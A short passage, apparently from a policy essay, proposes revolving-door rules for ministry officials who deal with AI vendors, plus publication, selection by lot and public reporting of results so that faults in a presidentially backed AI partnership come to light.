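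Five years is probably too long for AI. A ministry that already loses trained staff to better-paid jobs would struggle to hire engineers who knew they could not work in their own field afterwards. It could instead require officials to report any job talks with a vendor, take them off that vendor's contract at once, and bar them for two years from dealing with their old ministry on the vendor's behalf.

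People can gain from a partnership without getting a job or payment. A president who has announced one on television wants it to succeed, so a junior official who finds a fault may keep quiet. Codes of conduct rarely cover presidents. Rules that take effect without anyone's permission work better. If the contract takes effect only once it is published online, the audit office picks the assessor by lot, and the nurses' monthly results go straight to the public, faults can come to light without the junior official having to contradict the president.
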